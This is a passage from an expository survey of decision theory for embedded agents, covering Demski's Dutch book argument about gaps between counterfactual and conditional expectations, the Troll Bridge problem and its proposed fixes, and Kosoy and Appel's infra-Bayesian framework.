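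Taylor's main objection to this view is that it makes the value of an action depend on who is judging it. An observer with a faster computer may already know what the agent will do, and so can't use the same conditionals to judge whether the agent is choosing well. The agent can also become sure of its action too early and act on a spurious counterfactual. Taylor agreed that the view probably needs something like the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem. Taylor had held the view until shortly before writing the post, but came to prefer letting the agent's source code vary with its policy.

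Demski thinks Taylor's nonrealism combines two separate ideas: that there is no fact about the bill the agent leaves behind, and that proofs determine what the agent believes about it. We can accept the first idea without accepting the second.

### A ticket bought for $2 and sold for $1

The subjective theory allows an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to differ widely. Demski argued in 2020 that this exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

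A simple version of Newcomb's problem from *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* illustrates the argument. A small box always contains $1. A big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take the big box alone or both boxes, and treats the contents as fixed when it considers changing its action. It then gives the big box an even chance of being full, so its counterfactual expectations are $5 for taking the big box alone and $6 for taking both.

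| Action | Conditional expectation | Counterfactual expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Take the big box | $10 | $5 |
| Take both boxes | $1 | $6 |

A bookmaker now offers a ticket. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays $6 minus whatever the boxes contain. If the agent takes only the big box, the ticket pays nothing.

1. Before choosing, the agent bets according to its ordinary beliefs. There is a 1/2 chance that it will take both boxes, and in that case it expects them to contain $1. The ticket is worth 1/2 × ($6 − $1) = $2.50 to the agent, which buys it for $2.
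2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1. The agent can combine either choice of boxes with keeping or selling the ticket.
3. If it considers taking both boxes, it now uses its counterfactual expectation of $6. It expects the ticket to pay $6 − $6 = $0, so selling looks better by $1.
4. If it considers taking the big box alone, the ticket is worthless, so selling is again better by $1.
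5. The agent sells the ticket whichever boxes it takes, and it has lost $1.

This agent takes both boxes and finds $1. If it had kept the ticket, the ticket would have paid $5.

The same method works for any action whose two expectations differ. If the conditional expectation is higher, the ticket pays the difference in the other direction. Let p be the probability of the action and g the gap between its expectations. The ticket is worth p × g beforehand. The bookmaker sells it for slightly less than p × g and buys it back for half the sale price, so the agent loses slightly less than half of p × g.

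The loss shrinks as the agent becomes surer of its choice. If it thinks there is a 1% chance it will take the big box alone, the gap for taking both boxes is 10 cents, the ticket is worth 9.9 cents, and the bookmaker can win just under 5 cents.

### What the bookmaker has to assume

The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will do. It uses only the two expectations and the probability of the action, and the agent knows these too. But the argument makes several other assumptions:

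- Just before choosing, the agent gives the action a probability above 0.
- The bets don't change how likely each choice of boxes is, and the agent doesn't expect them to have side effects.
- The agent uses conditional expectations when it buys the ticket and counterfactual ones when it considers selling it.
- The agent's beliefs about its action don't change between the two offers.

Critics attacked the last assumption. Suppose that after buying the ticket, the agent works out that it will take both boxes. It is then sure that the big box is empty, so its counterfactual expectation for taking both boxes drops from $6 to $1. It now expects the ticket to pay $5, so it keeps the ticket.

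Demski replied that the agent makes no new observation between the offers, and that considering an action is different from knowing one will take it. He accepts that the argument doesn't apply to actions the agent is certain it won't take, though he thinks realistic agents are rarely that certain. The exception is large, because the five-and-ten problem arises when a program works out its own choice.

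Another critic considered an agent that takes some action only when it explores at random. When this agent acts deliberately, it sells its ticket on that action, but the ticket is worthless then anyway. If it cannot sell while exploring, it still holds the ticket when the ticket pays. Demski answered that a decision theory's advice should also be good for agents that explore, and that this theory's advice is to sell the ticket whatever they do.

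Academic philosophers have discussed similar arguments. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends an action that loses money on average, and extend it into a Dutch book that takes place over time. But in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) warns that for almost any two theories, there are cases where each does better on average than the other, and gives a case with a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory.

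This warning is less of a problem for Demski's conclusion than it would be for a general defence of evidential decision theory. He claims only that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, not that the agent should choose by the conditional ones.

### Bets that nobody can settle

Demski's second complaint about the permissive theory is that its agent may be unable to learn from experience. Suppose the agent faces the small Newcomb problem every day and gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, the market in unproved statements. Most of the money belongs to traders who think the boxes' contents don't depend on the choice. A rival trader bets that taking only the big box would yield $10 and that taking both boxes would yield $1.

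Suppose the agent takes the big box and gets $10. The majority concludes that the box was full, so it now values taking both boxes at $11. The agent didn't take both, so its observations can't correct this price. The rival was right about the predictor but has probably lost the money it bet on $1. An ordinary conditional bet would have returned its money, because the condition was false.

Demski suspects that the majority can therefore dominate forever, but he hasn't proved it. In the comments, a critic argued that the price of the untaken action might not move, in which case the rival would profit from the actions the agent does take. Demski said he would be glad if this were right.

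### Agreement outside the supposition

Demski proposes that an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations should match in every real situation, but may differ inside a supposition. This is meant to keep the agent from refusing to cross the bridge and from being exploited by the bookmaker. For example, if both expectations at the bridge are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, the bookmaker can't exploit the agent, because the expectations match.

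The proof that crossing is bad supposes that PA proves P, "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10", and that the agent crosses. The probabilistic version fails at line 4, "crossing doesn't have the higher expectation". Under these suppositions, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but the agent chooses by its counterfactual expectation, which can still be 10. It may therefore have crossed because crossing looked better, which isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.

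The proof therefore no longer shows that if P is provable, P is true, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. Since this argument doesn't give the agent a proof of P, its conditional expectation can stay at 10. The two expectations would have differed only if PA had proved P.

One reader worried that the agent must be willing to ignore a conclusive proof that its counterfactual expectation is wrong. Demski accepted this as necessary for crossing, since an agent whose expectations always follow its proofs can't reject the argument against crossing. He added that the agent never sees such a proof. Its confidence can come from having crossed many similar bridges safely.

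A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations differ. Demski considers this version unfair because the troll would be punishing every agent that doesn't choose by conditional expectations, and agents that do choose that way don't cross. No agent could then get the 10, so staying away wouldn't be wrong.

### The missing contract

In the example, the counterfactual and conditional expectations agree only because Demski chose numbers that make them agree. He wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". A full theory would need rules that bring the two expectations together as the agent gains experience, without forcing the counterfactual one to follow every proof.

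Curiosity could help make an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations equal. If the two keep differing for some action, the agent can learn something valuable by taking that action, so a patient agent will try it. Demski expects the difference to disappear if the agent gets good feedback and doesn't fear traps, meaning actions that do permanent harm. An agent that does fear a trap may never try the action.

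Adding conditional bets to the market would not get the agent across the bridge if PA proves that crossing causes an explosion. Suppose a contract on "the bridge explodes, given that the agent crosses" costs 30 cents. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes, pays nothing if the agent crosses safely, and refunds the 30 cents if the agent stays. A trader can build this contract from ordinary shares, by buying one share in "crosses and explodes" and three-tenths of a share in "doesn't cross". Given PA's proof, shares in "crosses safely" become worthless, so the contract's price has to rise to $1 and the agent stays off the bridge.

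Demski wants a contract that traders can't split up in this way. Its price would depend on what happens when the agent crosses, not on proofs about crossing. If every crossing were safe, anyone who bet on an explosion would lose money, whatever PA had proved.

This means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability. Some philosophers reject it as a definition because it fails when the condition has probability 0, but they normally accept its results in other cases. Demski would reject some of those results too. He thought someone might already have worked out a similar contract for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. He later admitted that the idea sounds like a hack.

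The new contracts would probably still need the chicken rule, because a bet on an action with probability 0 is always refunded. Demski doesn't think this brings back the bad proof. The agent could have crossed because the contracts favoured it, so the chicken rule would not be the only explanation for crossing.

The forum post *Pitfalls with Proofs* cited the proposal in July 2022, and a comment cited it in January 2026, but these citations don't supply the missing contract.

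### A troll that targets counterfactuals

Demski's most persistent critic in the comments doubted that only formal details were missing. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactual beliefs from some system of reasoning, X. A troll could then blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, rather than PA. If X can reason about the agent's program and its own proofs as PA does, the original argument works inside X too, and the agent refuses to cross. To avoid this, X has to lack some rule that PA has. The critic asked why the agent shouldn't then use X for everything instead of having two systems.

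Demski answered that X is meant to be extremely weak, because it has to describe situations that violate logic and so can't impose many logical rules. But he agreed that the concern is serious. A learning system with no built-in logic might come to trust rules like PA's, and the argument would then apply to it. The wrong initial distribution of money among the traders could have the same effect. His proposal therefore allows a rational agent to cross, but doesn't guarantee that every rational agent will.

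The critic also asked how the agent is supposed to calculate its counterfactual beliefs. An agent that starts out certain that crossing is worth 10 will cross, but only because its designer gave it the answer. And if nobody can point to the mistake in the Troll Bridge argument, an agent that learns to reason well should learn that argument too. Demski suggested that the mistake is the step from "A and B are not both true" to "if B were so, A would certainly be false". This step treats a material conditional as a counterfactual.

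Other doubts concerned the bookmaker. The argument assumes that it stands outside the world and can add bets without changing anything else, but a ticket that pays if the agent takes both boxes gives the agent a reason to take them. Demski proposes making the stakes so small that they matter only when two actions are almost tied. The critic was still uneasy about using an outside bettor to judge an agent that is part of the world. Demski says Garrabrant has a similar reservation and thinks probability applies only to things the agent can't affect.

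Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, asked why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer. Demski conceded that this is a weakness, but he still trusts Dutch book arguments because they lead to rules that seem right for other reasons.

### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy judges agents by how much utility they can guarantee, not by whether a bookmaker could exploit them. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces infra-Bayesianism, a framework Kosoy developed with Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong, and for environments that can simulate what the agent will do later and reward or punish it now.

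An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified, so it allows a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in the set. Suppose the agent plays rock-paper-scissors for $1 against an opponent that can predict its decisions but not its dice. Any fixed choice could lose $1, but choosing by a fair die guarantees an average of $0, so the agent rolls the die.

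Kosoy and Appel deal with predictors by including an environment for each policy the predictor might have expected. If the agent deviates from the expected policy, the model gives it infinite utility, an outcome they call Nirvana. In the small Newcomb problem, an agent that takes the big box finds $10 if the predictor expected this and reaches Nirvana if it didn't. The worst case is therefore $10 for taking the big box and $1 for taking both, and the agent takes the big box because it chooses the action with the best worst case. In classical logic, a contradictory supposition can give an action any payoff, but here it always gives infinite utility, so it is never the worst case and never affects the comparison.

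This still requires someone to specify what the predictor is predicting. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel address how to find the agent in the physical world. Their hypotheses cover both the results of computations and the state of the universe. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running, so that the agent can locate itself. Kosoy has explained that the method needs open probabilities because ordinary ones would imply that more or less every program is always running.

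Demski's main reservation about infra-Bayesianism is that it doesn't "respect logic", meaning that it doesn't give probability 1 to whatever the agent can prove. Kosoy asked for an example of an infra-Bayesian agent failing for this reason, and Demski had none. He thinks it quite plausible that such agents would cross the bridge, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off it. But they might cross without revealing what is wrong with the proof. Kosoy suggested studying the bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the family that includes provability logic, but didn't know what would result.

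In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication, Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems but no new difficulties. Kosoy had worked mainly on simpler learning problems. Kosoy thinks the strongest objection is to the framework's monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse for the agent. People don't seem to have such preferences, since there are many things they would rather not have happen.
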